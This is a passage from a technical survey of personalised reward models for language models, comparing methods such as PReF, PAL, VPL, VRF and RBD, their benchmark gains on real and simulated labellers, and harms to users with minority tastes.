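*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proposed nearly the same formula as LoRe at about the same time. They differ mainly in how they learn the shared part.

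PReF, the method in the first of these papers, arranges the training data in a table with one row per labeller and one column per pair of responses. Each entry records which response the labeller preferred. Fitting the base rewards and the labellers' weights together is unstable, because the model multiplies one unknown by the other and different random starts can lead to different solutions. PReF therefore begins with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a table with a few factors, and then improves the result by maximum likelihood. It also penalises large labeller weights, because doubling every weight and halving every base reward would not change the predictions.

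The decomposition needs several people to judge the same pairs, so PReF depends on recurring items during training. Most preference datasets lack this overlap. PRISM, a collection of conversations between about 1,500 people and various chatbots, had none, so the researchers used a language model to simulate how 50 of the participants would judge each pair.

PReF fits a new labeller's weights, which can be positive or negative, with the same penalised regression that produced Omar's first estimates. It also chooses which comparisons to ask the labeller for. Like the inverse-norm rule, it picks the direction that earlier answers have tested least, but answers that were easy to predict count for less. In tests with simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

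PReF can also generate a pair of responses that differ in the direction being tested. This is more practical than with 768 raw features because PReF used only six or eight base rewards. With 40 answers per user, using more than six base rewards brought little improvement. Some of the base rewards had recognisable meanings. Given the responses with the highest and lowest scores, GPT-4 produced labels that included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

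Barreto and colleagues train a whole language model to produce the shared features, whereas LoRe in its experiments trains only the table V on top of a frozen model. They also work out how to divide a budget of comparisons between labellers. With m labellers who make n comparisons each, the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population is roughly proportional to

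√( (A/n + B) / m )

A measures how much the error varies between one labeller's comparisons, and B measures how much the average error varies between labellers. More comparisons per labeller reduce only the term containing A. If A is 0.2, B is 0.02 and the developer can afford 10,000 comparisons, a hundred labellers with 100 comparisons each give a standard error of about 0.015, while a thousand labellers with ten each give about 0.006.

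The developer needs at least a few comparisons from each labeller to learn any shared features. Getting every comparison from a different person would be best by this measure, but the data would then show only how the population splits on each pair, not which preferences go together.

To test their model, the researchers defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated labeller liked or disliked each property, giving 8,192 possible labellers. After ten comparisons from a new labeller, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of that labeller's other choices. The researchers also trained an ordinary reward model without data on who made each comparison, then adapted its final layer to the same ten comparisons. This adaptation did not improve its predictions.

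Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between people miss how those people differ. If so, that is a problem for methods such as Off-C²PL, which compares labellers by features from a pre-trained language model. Another possible explanation is that ten comparisons were too few to adapt the final layer, which has far more than 32 weights.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from a different idea of what a preference is. In one version of PAL, each labeller has an ideal point, and they prefer whichever response is closer to it. Someone whose ideal answer is 200 words long will prefer 150 words to either 50 or 400. A single weight on length can't express this, because it always favours either the shorter or the longer answer. PAL's reward is

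r_u(x, a) = −‖f(x, a) − f(P w_u)‖²

where P contains K prototype ideal points, w_u mixes them, and f is a learned function that places responses and ideal points in the same space. The weights are again non-negative and add up to 1. The recommender counterpart is the interview method of Nguyen and colleagues, which also places users and items in one space.

In PAL's other version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so the model can represent a labeller who wants one style for a recipe and another for legal advice. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula, with a particular way of computing the basis rewards.

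For a labeller with no comparisons, Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of the existing labellers, which they liken to Netflix's recommendations for new accounts. LoRe's formula does not determine an answer in this case, because every set of weights fits an empty record equally well. PReF's penalty leads it to predict that the labeller is indifferent between all responses.

PAL was tested on a version of Reddit TL;DR in which most labellers always preferred the longer summary and the rest preferred the shorter one. It needed only 20 comparisons to predict new labellers' choices about as well as those of existing ones. However, it only had to work out which of the two groups a new labeller belonged to, which is much easier than learning a real person's taste.

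### Encoding a labeller's comparisons

The methods described so far run a small optimisation for every new labeller. Another approach trains an encoder, a neural network that takes a set of a labeller's comparisons and outputs a description of that labeller. This resembles Deezer's network, which predicts a listener's factors from their first day of activity.

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an encoder to turn the labeller's comparisons into a list of numbers. The reward model takes this list as an additional input when it scores a response. During training, the method adds random noise to the list, so the reward model learns sensible scores for a range of possible lists, including those of people it has not seen.

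VPL stores nothing for individual labellers, so in LoRe's experiments VPL had about 2.4 million trainable parameters however many labellers there were. LoRe is much smaller for a thousand labellers, but it grows with the number of labellers. With 50 columns, it would become larger than VPL at about 43,000 labellers if the developer kept everyone's weights.

An encoder can also fail to use the comparisons. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's predictions for new labellers hardly improved with more comparisons. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that VPL is prone to posterior collapse when people have made few comparisons. The encoder then produces much the same description for everyone, and the reward model learns to ignore it.

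Their own method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), combines an encoder with LoRe's shared basis rewards. The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution, whose mean is an estimate of where the labeller's tastes lie and whose variance expresses how uncertain that estimate is. VRF then merges the distributions, giving more weight to those with smaller variances:

μ_u = Σ(μ_i/s_i²) / Σ(1/s_i²) and s_u² = 1 / Σ(1/s_i²)

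In one dimension, suppose Omar's first comparison places him at 1 with variance 1, and his second places him at 3 with variance 4. The merged estimate is 1.4, with variance 0.8. It is closer to the first comparison's estimate because that one is more certain.

Each basis reward has a normal distribution in the same space. VRF measures the distance from the labeller's distribution to each one and gives more weight to the nearer ones. If two basis rewards are centred at 0 and 2, with the same variance as Omar's estimate, the squared distances are 1.96 and 0.36. At the simplest setting, the weights are proportional to e^(−1.96) and e^(−0.36), which gives 17% and 83%.

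Lee and colleagues want the variance to be large both for people with few comparisons and for people whose preferences vary. The formula handles the first case, because every additional comparison reduces the variance. It is doubtful that it handles the second, because each variance comes from a single comparison, so the merged variance does not depend on whether the comparisons agree. If Omar's second comparison had placed him at −3 instead of 3, the merged estimate would move to 0.2 but its variance would still be 0.8.

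VRF accounts for disagreement between the basis rewards in a separate step. Suppose a labeller's weight is split evenly between two basis rewards, one favouring response A by 3 points and the other favouring response B by 1 point. A's average lead is 1 point, which the BTL model turns into a 73% probability that the labeller prefers A. VRF then uses the variance of the two leads, which is 4, to lower the probability to 65%. This can prevent overconfident predictions, but it never changes which response the model ranks higher.

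Encoders are also fast. In the researchers' test, VRF took 0.6 milliseconds to work out a new labeller's weights, while PAL, LoRe and PReF took 83 to 114 milliseconds. These times exclude running the language model on the comparisons, which every method has to do.

### Graphs, starting points, prototypes and prompts

CoPL (2025) builds a graph that links labellers to the responses they have judged, just as graph-based recommenders link users to films. Labellers who judged the same responses are therefore connected, and the model can use the choices of similar labellers to learn the preferences of someone who has made few comparisons. This approach requires different labellers to judge the same responses, but chatbot conversations usually lack this overlap.

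Meta Reward Modeling (2026) learns starting weights that adapt well to a new labeller after a few comparisons. MeLU took the same approach to film ratings. In Omar's example, one comparison put all the weight on a single column. Learned starting weights could help with this problem, because a short adjustment from a good starting point would stay closer to what most labellers prefer.

P-GenRM (2026) groups existing users into prototypes and uses the preferences of similar users to make up for a newcomer's sparse data, much as Deezer does with its clusters of listeners.

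A developer can also leave out the labeller weights and put the comparisons directly in a language model's prompt. The recommender counterpart is to give a language model someone's viewing history and ask what they should watch next. Barreto and colleagues gave two models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten comparisons from a simulated labeller, and neither predicted the labeller's other choices better than chance. The simulated labeller took into account how many adverbs an answer contained, which real people rarely do, so a language model's knowledge of ordinary tastes would have been little help. Newer models may do better.

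FSPO (2025) trains a language model with many simulated users so that it learns to infer a person's preferences from a few examples in the prompt. When a new person arrives, P-TTT (2026) instead trains briefly on their comparisons, which is closer to the gradient steps that MeLU takes for each new viewer.

### From scores to responses

A reward model only scores responses. A film service can make recommendations from scores alone because it already has the films, but a chatbot also needs to write its responses. The simplest approach is best-of-N, in which the language model writes N responses and the system shows the one with the highest predicted reward for that person. Barreto and colleagues tested this with up to 40 candidates per prompt. As the number of candidates grew, simulated labellers increasingly preferred the response chosen by the adapted model to the one chosen by an ordinary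 reward model. However, the language model has to write all N responses to deliver one.

Another approach steers the language model as it writes. LoRe's structure is convenient for this, because the developer can train one language model for each of the K basis rewards and combine them using the labeller's weights. Suppose that each model maximises its basis reward, with the usual penalty for straying from the original language model. Because the weights add up to 1, the best policy for labeller u then gives each response a probability proportional to

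π_1(a | x)^(w_1) × π_2(a | x)^(w_2) × … × π_K(a | x)^(w_K)

where π_k(a | x) is the probability that the k-th model gives response a to prompt x. Suppose that only two responses are possible, one short and one long. The model trained to be short picks the short one 80% of the time, and the model trained to be formal picks it 30% of the time. With Omar's weights of 0.67 and 0.33, the combination picks the short response about 66% of the time.

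The developer can adapt to a new labeller by changing the weights in the combination, without training the language models further. But the developer has to store K language models and run all of them for every response. The combination is also an approximation in practice, because the formula applies to complete responses and a language model writes one token at a time. For some of its tests, PReF used another steering method, which needs only one language model and leaves that model's parameters unchanged.

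The third option is to train a language model on the personalised reward, as in standard RLHF. Bose and colleagues rule out training a separate model for each person as infeasible. Training one model per group is more realistic when there are only a few groups, such as the prototypes in PAL or a jury that represents a particular community.

### Tests with people

Testing whether people like the resulting responses is harder than testing whether a model predicts their choices, because the labellers in an existing dataset are no longer available to judge new responses. Researchers usually ask a language model to judge instead, but Bose and colleagues warn that such judges tend to favour majority tastes. Two of these methods have been tested in small studies with people.

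FSPO's researchers report that it won 70% of comparisons with real users on open-ended questions, although its training preferences came from simulated ones.

The PReF study recruited 28 volunteers. Each saw 30 prompts with two responses and could choose either response or neither. PReF selected the first 15 pairs to learn the person's preferences. The other 15 tested the result by pairing GPT-4o's default response with a personalised revision of it. Participants did not know there were two parts. The personalised response won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This figure comes from people who had given 15 answers, although the paper's abstract mentions only ten.

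To produce the personalised response, the researchers had GPT-4o revise its default answer in many styles, and picked the version with the highest predicted reward for that participant. The styles combined traits from seven categories: length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. The base rewards came from 84 simulated users, each with preferences in two of these categories. The shared part of the model used no human choices, so the result suggests that rewards learned from simulated users can carry over to people to some extent.

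PReF did better with simulated users. In a test with the same seven categories, its responses beat the language model's default 83% of the time after ten answers and 85% after 20. Real users may care about something outside the seven categories, such as whether the answer is correct, or may have no strong preference within them. Consistent with this, some of the 25 participants in the paper's breakdown of results chose the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

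The study also can't show how much of the 67% came from personalisation. The default response was GPT-4o's first attempt, while the personalised one was the best of a large pool of revisions. If most participants liked, for example, a more engaging style, a revision chosen for the average person would also have beaten the default. Adding a third response from the same pool, chosen with the average participant's weights, would have tested this.

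## How much adaptation gains with real labellers

A personalised reward model can predict a new labeller's choices just by learning what most people like, so researchers have to compare it with a model that treats everyone the same to measure what adaptation adds. In most tests on real people's choices, adapting to the new labeller added at most about two percentage points of accuracy. With simulated labellers, the gain has reached 25 points.

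### Designing a fair test

A fair test holds out whole labellers, not just some of each labeller's comparisons. The researcher trains the model on the remaining labellers, gives it k comparisons from each new labeller, and measures how often it correctly predicts that person's other choices, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A method can beat a single shared reward model on labellers it trained on but do worse than that model on new ones. Lee and colleagues, who developed variational reward factorisation (VRF), found this when they ran PReF on simulated labellers. PReF predicted 94% of the choices of labellers it had trained on but only 81% of the choices of new ones, while a single shared reward model predicted about 90% for both groups.

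The shared model needs to be trained on data from the same people as the personalised one. Cai, Li and colleagues found in *One Adapts to Any* (2026) that an off-the-shelf reward model is too weak a baseline. On PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, an off-the-shelf model predicted 59.5% of new labellers' choices. A shared model trained on other participants predicted 64.2% without personalisation.

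Another useful baseline is a model fitted only to the labeller's own data, which usually does worse than the shared model when there are few comparisons. On a nearly unaltered version of PRISM with 15 comparisons per person, Eldagla and colleagues correctly predicted 54% of choices with preference vectors fitted to individuals and 57% with one vector for everybody. They also scored each person's choices with a stranger's vector. If a stranger's vector predicts the choices just as well, the model has learned nothing useful about the individual.

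Software errors can also inflate scores. The bug Eldagla and colleagues found in LoRe's data preparation put brackets and quotation marks around rejected responses but not chosen ones, so a model could identify the rejected response from its punctuation, including in the test data. Fixing it lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Even a perfect model can't predict every choice, because people contradict themselves. In his four comparisons, Omar, the labeller in the earlier examples, chose the more likely answer 73%, 62%, 82% and 62% of the time. Someone who knew his true weights would predict only about 70% of his choices on those pairs.

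A researcher can estimate this ceiling by asking people to judge the same pairs twice. Suppose a labeller gives the same answer 75% of the time, and remembering the first answer doesn't affect the second. If every pair is equally difficult, the probability p of the more likely choice satisfies p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75, so p is 0.85 and the ceiling is 85%. If the labeller is certain about half the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest, the ceiling is 75%. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs give ceilings between these two.

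Without repeated judgements, disagreement between people is hard to distinguish from inconsistency within each person. Suppose that in every pair, 65% of labellers choose the shorter answer. The same 65% may always want short answers while the others always want long ones, and a personalised model could then predict every choice. Or each labeller may choose the short answer with a probability of 65%, and then no model can expect to predict more than 65% of choices correctly. If each labeller judges only one pair, the data can't distinguish the two cases. Having each labeller judge several different pairs helps only as far as the model can recognise what those pairs have in common.

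Bellcore's researchers estimated an upper limit on the performance of their video recommender by having people rate the same videos twice. None of the studies in this section reports a similar estimate, so it is unclear how close an accuracy of 65% is to the limit.

### Real and simulated labellers

PRISM contains ratings by real people in 75 countries, many from conversations about values and controversial topics. At each turn of a conversation, participants rated several responses from 1 to 100, and researchers convert these ratings into comparisons. Cai and colleagues kept the 1,287 people who had at least six dialogues. These people averaged about six dialogues each, so a test that uses half of each person's dialogues for adaptation has only about three per person to learn from.

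Far fewer people judged the Reddit summaries, which Liu and colleagues used to test their clustering algorithm, but each person made many more comparisons. Cai and colleagues kept 40 labellers, with about 3,750 comparisons each. They gave the model 50 comparisons from each new labeller.

Community Alignment is a newer collection of real judgements from about 15,000 people in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 people from those with at least 50 usable comparisons in English, and half of the sample had at least 225.

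PersonalLLM contains no human choices. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and eight responses to each from leading language models of the time. Ten existing reward models scored every response. Each simulated user i has ten random weights, and their reward for a response is

R_i(x, a) = Σ w_ib RM_b(x, a)

where RM_b is the score from reward model b. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A setting called α controls how they vary. When α is very small, each user is close to one of the ten reward models, and as it grows, users become more alike.

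This gives personalised models two advantages they wouldn't have in tests with people. The simulated users always prefer the response with the higher score, so the ceiling is 100%. Their preferences are also mixtures of a few shared rewards, as LoRe and similar methods assume. Zollo and colleagues designed the dataset as a challenging environment for developing methods, and don't claim that the users closely represent human behaviour. The simulated users disagree with each other much more than personas played by a language model do. A majority of users preferred the most popular response on about half the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for the personas.

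### Results

The table compares shared and adapted models within each study. Meta Reward Modeling, Cai and colleagues' method, learns starting weights for new labellers. P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *P-GenRM*) writes a description of the user and a set of scoring criteria before it judges a response. P-TTT (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Using Context Is Not Enough*) adjusts some of the reward model's parameters to the user's comparisons. RBD is Eldagla and colleagues' reward basis decomposition.

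| Data | Method | Comparisons from each person | Shared model | Adapted model | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Real people** | | | | | |
| PRISM | Meta Reward Modeling | About 3 dialogues | 64.2% | 64.9% | 0.7 |
| PRISM | VRF | A small set | 60.2% | 61.6% | 1.4 |
| Reddit summaries | Meta Reward Modeling | 50 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 1.3 |
| Reddit summaries | VRF | A small set | 60.4% | 62.4% | 2.0 |
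| Community Alignment | RBD | 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| Community Alignment | RBD | 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |
| PRISM, filtered | P-GenRM | 3 | 63.3% | 65.3% | 2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | P-GenRM | 3 | 67.2% | 72.7% | 5.5 |
| **Simulated users** | | | | | |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | VRF | A small set | 90.5% | 95.1% | 4.6 |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | VRF | A small set | 94.6% | 96.4% | 1.8 |
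| PersonalLLM | P-TTT | 4 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| Two types of user | P-TTT | 4 | 49.9% | 74.5% | 24.6 |
| Four types of user | P-TTT | 4 | 58.5% | 64.6% | 6.1 |

Meta Reward Modeling, VRF and RBD were scored on labellers held out of training, and the Reddit rows use 150 training comparisons per labeller. P-TTT's PersonalLLM score combines results for 100 familiar users and 20 new ones, and its tests with two and four types of user used the same types as in training. Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on new users with a separate dataset, discussed below.

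Most other personalised methods did no better than a shared model on real choices. In Cai and colleagues' test on PRISM, the shared model scored 64.2% for new labellers, compared with 64.0% for VPL, 63.1% for LoRe and 61.4% for PAL. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe gained 0.6 points.

Cai and colleagues emphasise slightly better scores for their method than those in the table, 65.2% on PRISM and 69.8% on Reddit. But that version uses features from a newer reward model than the main baselines do. The table uses the version with the older features for a fairer comparison.

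The largest gain on real data is P-GenRM's 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena, measured on 131 people whose data another research team had selected as especially suitable for personalisation. P-GenRM's score and the shared model's score each have a standard error of about 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the gain is only about twice its own standard error. The two models also differ in more than personalisation, because P-GenRM reasons in text before scoring and the shared model produces a score directly. Averaging 24 scores per response, eight of them based on similar users, raised P-GenRM's accuracy to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM.

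One experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a user's own history matters to P-GenRM. When the model used the preferences of eight similar users instead of the user's own, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. But a model that relies heavily on a user's history will do badly when given other people's, so this drop doesn't show how much the user's own history adds.

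To test new users, Zhang and colleagues used LaMP-QA, a dataset of personal questions. Six language models answered the questions, and three models, including two of those six, scored the answers. No people judged them. Each reward model then had to reproduce the resulting ranking of the six answering models. P-GenRM's average rank correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a much larger general model. With six items, the correlation can only change in steps of 0.057, and P-GenRM was one step ahead on two topics and one step behind on the third.

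### Why simulated gains are larger

The gain depends heavily on the choice of test pairs. Lee and colleagues' shared model predicted about 90% of choices on PersonalLLM, but Wang and colleagues' shared model scored 50% on data with the same name, probably because the two teams selected very different pairs. Personalisation can gain the most on pairs that split users evenly, where a shared model can't do better than chance, and almost nothing on pairs where nearly everyone agrees.

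Wang and colleagues use an extreme case with two types of user, one who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest response. The model only has to work out which of two familiar types a user is, much as PAL did with labellers who preferred long or short summaries.

Personalised models can do worse than a shared model even when the users are simulated. On PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues found this for new users with VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF, at every level of diversity. Only VRF did better than the shared model.

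Simulations can still show whether a model uses the choices it receives. Wang and colleagues put four of a user's comparisons in a small language model's prompt, then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" so that they implied the opposite preference for the test pair. The model changed its prediction only 14% of the time, compared with 78% for P-TTT. Comparisons in the prompt had greatly improved the first model's accuracy on its training data, so it was using them somehow, perhaps by recognising earlier questions. Instructions to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and larger ones may follow the labels better.

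### Separating shared preferences from individual ones

Personalised models often have better shared components than the baselines they are compared with. RBD makes it possible to measure the individual part separately, because it divides a labeller's weights into the shared part w̄ and the individual part δ_u. Training minimises

−(1/n) Σ log σ(z_i·V(w̄ + δ_u)) + λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ (1/U) Σ ‖V δ_u‖²

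Here n is the total number of comparisons, U is the number of labellers, and V contains the shared basis rewards. The first term measures how badly the model predicts the choices. The other two penalise large shared preferences and large individual differences. After tuning, Eldagla and colleagues' penalty on individual differences was a thousand times as strong as the one on shared preferences. Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves an ordinary shared reward model.

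On Community Alignment, RBD predicted about 67% of held-out choices by the labellers it had trained on, 3 points more than the original reward model. LoRe predicted only 61%, 3 points below the original model, although it had fitted 99.5% of its training choices. This gap suggests that it had memorised the training data.

All of RBD's improvement came from the shared part. Removing the individual parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The strong penalty didn't cause this, because the result was the same without it. The individual parts also showed no benefit among the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250.

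They then trained the model on 140 people and tested it on 60 new ones. The shared preferences alone predicted 66.6% of the new labellers' choices. Adapting to five comparisons lowered this to 65.4%, and adapting to 50 gave 66.1%. These differences are within about one or two standard deviations across three random starts, so they don't show that adaptation hurts, but there is no sign that it helps.

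On PRISM and Community Alignment, a labeller's own preference vector predicted their choices about as well as another labeller's did. A method that can't detect individual preferences would produce the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested theirs on 60 simulated labellers to whom they had given individual preferences. There, a labeller's own vector predicted their choices 40 points better than another labeller's did.

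The researchers also divided PRISM's participants into two artificial groups and altered the response features so that the groups had opposite preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per person, so PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a strong preference. But the planted preference was large, about half the size of a typical difference between two responses, and it divided people into only two groups. Weaker or more varied preferences could have gone undetected.

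A more serious limitation is that the researchers planted the preferences in the reward model's own features. Their experiment shows that RBD can find a difference the features already represent, but not whether the features represent how real people differ. Barreto and colleagues' experiments with features trained on anonymous choices suggest they may not. Training the features on individual labellers' data might reveal differences that RBD missed. VRF does train its features, which may help explain its slightly larger gains.

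The shared part of RBD was stable. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves, each half's shared preferences predicted the other half's choices almost as well as its own. These preferences partly matched qualities such as confidence, helpfulness and fluency, and were largely unrelated to length. The names are approximate because the researchers defined each quality with examples written by a language model, and examples from different models gave different results, including opposite results for repetition.

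### Choosing responses without a user's comparisons

If shared preferences account for most of the accuracy, a system might not need comparisons from each user. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, using explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular person. Their data came from Amazon, Yelp and Google, where each user had already written their own review-style explanation. A language model wrote 64 candidate explanations from a summary of the user, and the task was to pick the one closest to the user's own text.

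Their ranking model has only 2.8 million parameters. It scores each candidate using the numbers that the language model has already computed for the request, the user's profile and that candidate. The researchers trained it on sets of candidates labelled by how closely each one matched what a user had written. It used no labelled comparisons from the user it was serving, while the competing methods received comparisons built from up to eight of that user's earlier interactions.

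The score, ROUGE-L, measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Labelled comparisons from the user | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues' ranking model | No | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | Yes | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | Yes | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| LoRe | Yes | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| GPO | Yes | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |

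The ranking model matched VPL, the best of the methods that describe each user with a short list of weights or similar numbers. GPO, which predicts a person's choices directly from their earlier ones, scored about 0.005 higher on each dataset, so comparisons from the user may still have helped somewhat.

Swapping one user's fitted parameters or examples for another's changed the trained methods' scores by at most 0.0008. GPO's small advantage therefore seems to come from a better general model rather than from what it learned about the individual. Ma and colleagues explain that the language model had already used the profile to write the candidates, so choosing among them mostly required judging which was closest to the user's own text.

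This result suggests that a personalised reward model would add less when the language model already has a description of the user. It doesn't establish this for new labellers, because the comparison used people whose earlier interactions were in the training data, and because copying someone's wording is different from giving them the answer they would prefer.

### How the gain changes with more comparisons

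If a method is learning about the individual, its advantage over a shared model should grow with the number of comparisons it has from that person. VRF's results on PRISM don't clearly show this. It was the most accurate method tested with one, three, five, seven and nine comparisons, but its lead over the next-best method, PAL, was largest with one, at 1.9 points. One comparison reveals very little about a person, so much of that lead probably came from what VRF had learned about people in general.

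Cai and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with more comparisons for every method they tested, though LoRe needed more comparisons than the others before it improved noticeably. RBD's accuracy approached that of its shared part but did not exceed it.

P-GenRM improved the most. On Chatbot Arena, it predicted 59.8% of choices with one comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The shared model predicted 67.2%, more than P-GenRM did with one or two comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that three comparisons are the minimum for recognising a consistent pattern. The benchmark includes so few people that the jump between two and three comparisons needs confirmation on other data.

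### Whether the gains exceed noise

Small gains can still be real. Suppose two models make different predictions on 10% of 15,000 test comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.1/15,000), or about 0.26 percentage points, so a gain of 1 point would be easy to detect. PRISM is large enough for this kind of test. The Reddit data also has many comparisons, but each test includes only 20 new labellers, so a few unusual people could change the result.

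Cai and colleagues repeated their tests with 20 random divisions of the labellers. Accuracy typically varied by about half a point on PRISM and one point on Reddit, and they report that the version with newer features was significantly better than the best baseline, so the gains are unlikely to result from a lucky division. But all 20 divisions reuse the same people, so we can learn little from them about how the method would work on a different population.

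Claims about the people whose choices a model predicts worst need the same caution. Meta Reward Modeling correctly predicted only 37.9% of choices for the lowest-scoring tenth of new PRISM labellers, which is worse than guessing. A version that fitted each person's weights independently scored slightly lower, at 36.1%. But when each person has only a few test comparisons, some will have low scores by chance. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had 15 test comparisons, the lowest tenth would still average about 43%, so most of the apparent gap between these labellers and the average could be noise.

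### Untested conditions

Researchers have tested adaptation to new labellers mainly by holding out part of a dataset, so the new people answered the same kinds of questions under the same conditions as the people in the training data. Predicting choices in a different dataset is harder. When Eldagla and colleagues applied the shared preferences learned from PRISM to Community Alignment, they correctly predicted 59.8% of choices, compared with 63.6% for the original reward model without any training on PRISM. Preferences that improve predictions for one group can make them worse for another, even before any adaptation to individuals.

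The datasets also exclude some of the people for whom cold start matters most. Cai and colleagues removed PRISM participants with fewer than six dialogues, and Eldagla and colleagues removed Community Alignment participants with fewer than 50 usable comparisons. People who leave after a few answers may differ from those who stay longer.

These tests also don't follow anyone over time. They treat a person's preferences as fixed, although Omar might want short answers at work and longer ones when he is learning a new subject. A service could learn from months of conversations, which might reveal stable preferences that a few comparisons miss, or show that its early guesses are out of date. Cai and colleagues also note that predicting choices accurately doesn't guarantee better responses or more satisfied users. To find out whether adaptation is worthwhile, researchers would need to give real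 newcomers personalised and shared versions of the same service and ask them to judge it repeatedly over time.

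## Harms to users when preferences are inferred from others

Average accuracy does not show which users get the wrong guesses. Suppose that 90 of a service's 100 users prefer thrillers and ten prefer opera, and that it guesses each user's preference correctly 80% of the time. The service correctly identifies eight opera fans but also mistakes 18 thriller fans for opera fans. Most of the people it identifies as opera fans actually prefer thrillers, so it pleases the most users by recommending thrillers to everyone. Recommending opera to the people it identifies as opera fans would please more users only if its guesses were more than 90% accurate.

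### People with unusual tastes

*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (2025) analyses a similar problem in a model with a majority and a minority. When measurement errors are symmetric, the share of people who receive minority content never exceeds the minority's share of the population. With moderate Gaussian errors, the share receiving minority content shrinks as the errors grow. A service has the least data on newcomers, so newcomers with minority tastes are likely to suffer most.

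Recommenders that describe all users with the same few factors can serve minority users badly. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) examines a recommender that keeps only the strongest patterns in its table of ratings. If the minority's patterns are too weak to be kept, the recommender can't represent what the minority likes. Majority users then get their favourite items, while minority users get popular items they dislike. The paper's remedy is for majority users to give high ratings to items the minority prefers. This can help the minority without harming the majority, but it requires many people to misreport their tastes for someone else's benefit.

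*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) compared recommendation quality across groups of users, using about 359,000 Last.fm listening records and 6,040 MovieLens rating histories. On both datasets, recommendations were better for men than for women, and accuracy fell with users' age. On Last.fm, recommendations were also better for people from countries with more users.

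The best predictors of recommendation accuracy were how much a person used the service and then how popular their tastes were, ahead of any demographic trait. Of the Last.fm users aged 34 or over, 24% were in the lightest-use group, compared with 8% of those aged 19 or 20. Light use may partly explain the poor recommendations, but poor recommendations may also drive people away. The researchers excluded Last.fm users with 40 or fewer artists, so the results don't show how large the gaps are for newcomers.

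Labellers with unusual opinions face a similar problem, because algorithms predict their ratings less accurately. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of people's ratings of English texts. They measured each labeller's disagreement as the average share of other labellers who gave the same text a different rating. The squared prediction error rose by 0.025 for each additional standard deviation of disagreement, where 1 is the square of the full rating range. On a 100-point scale, that would increase a typical error of 25 points to about 30.

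The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference. Some of the people who disagreed may have answered carelessly, since random answers also differ from other people's and are hard to predict.

A separate model for each person can protect people with minority preferences, but it needs a lot of data. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A shared reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, while a model trained only on the user's own choices captured them and one that combined individual and shared learning partly did. For new users with 30 to 300 comparisons, using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only marginally better than using the shared model.

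A more practical remedy is to make better use of the neighbours such people do have. Liu, Weis and colleagues' *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that very active users with niche tastes made up about a quarter of users in three datasets but supplied 38–45% of the interactions. Adding data from more of these users improved recommendations for users overall more than adding data from any other group. Giving their choices more weight in Bayesian personalised ranking also reduced the bias towards popular items and could improve overall accuracy. But "niche" here means the half of users with the less popular tastes, so the result may not hold for someone whose tastes hardly anyone shares.

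### When a guess becomes a stereotype

Deezer's results suggest that age and country can help predict a new user's taste in music. A chatbot can infer such facts from what a person writes, even if nobody has asked for them.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three language models with 14,000 simulated conversations. In some, the user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a group. The researchers examined the models' answers and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations.

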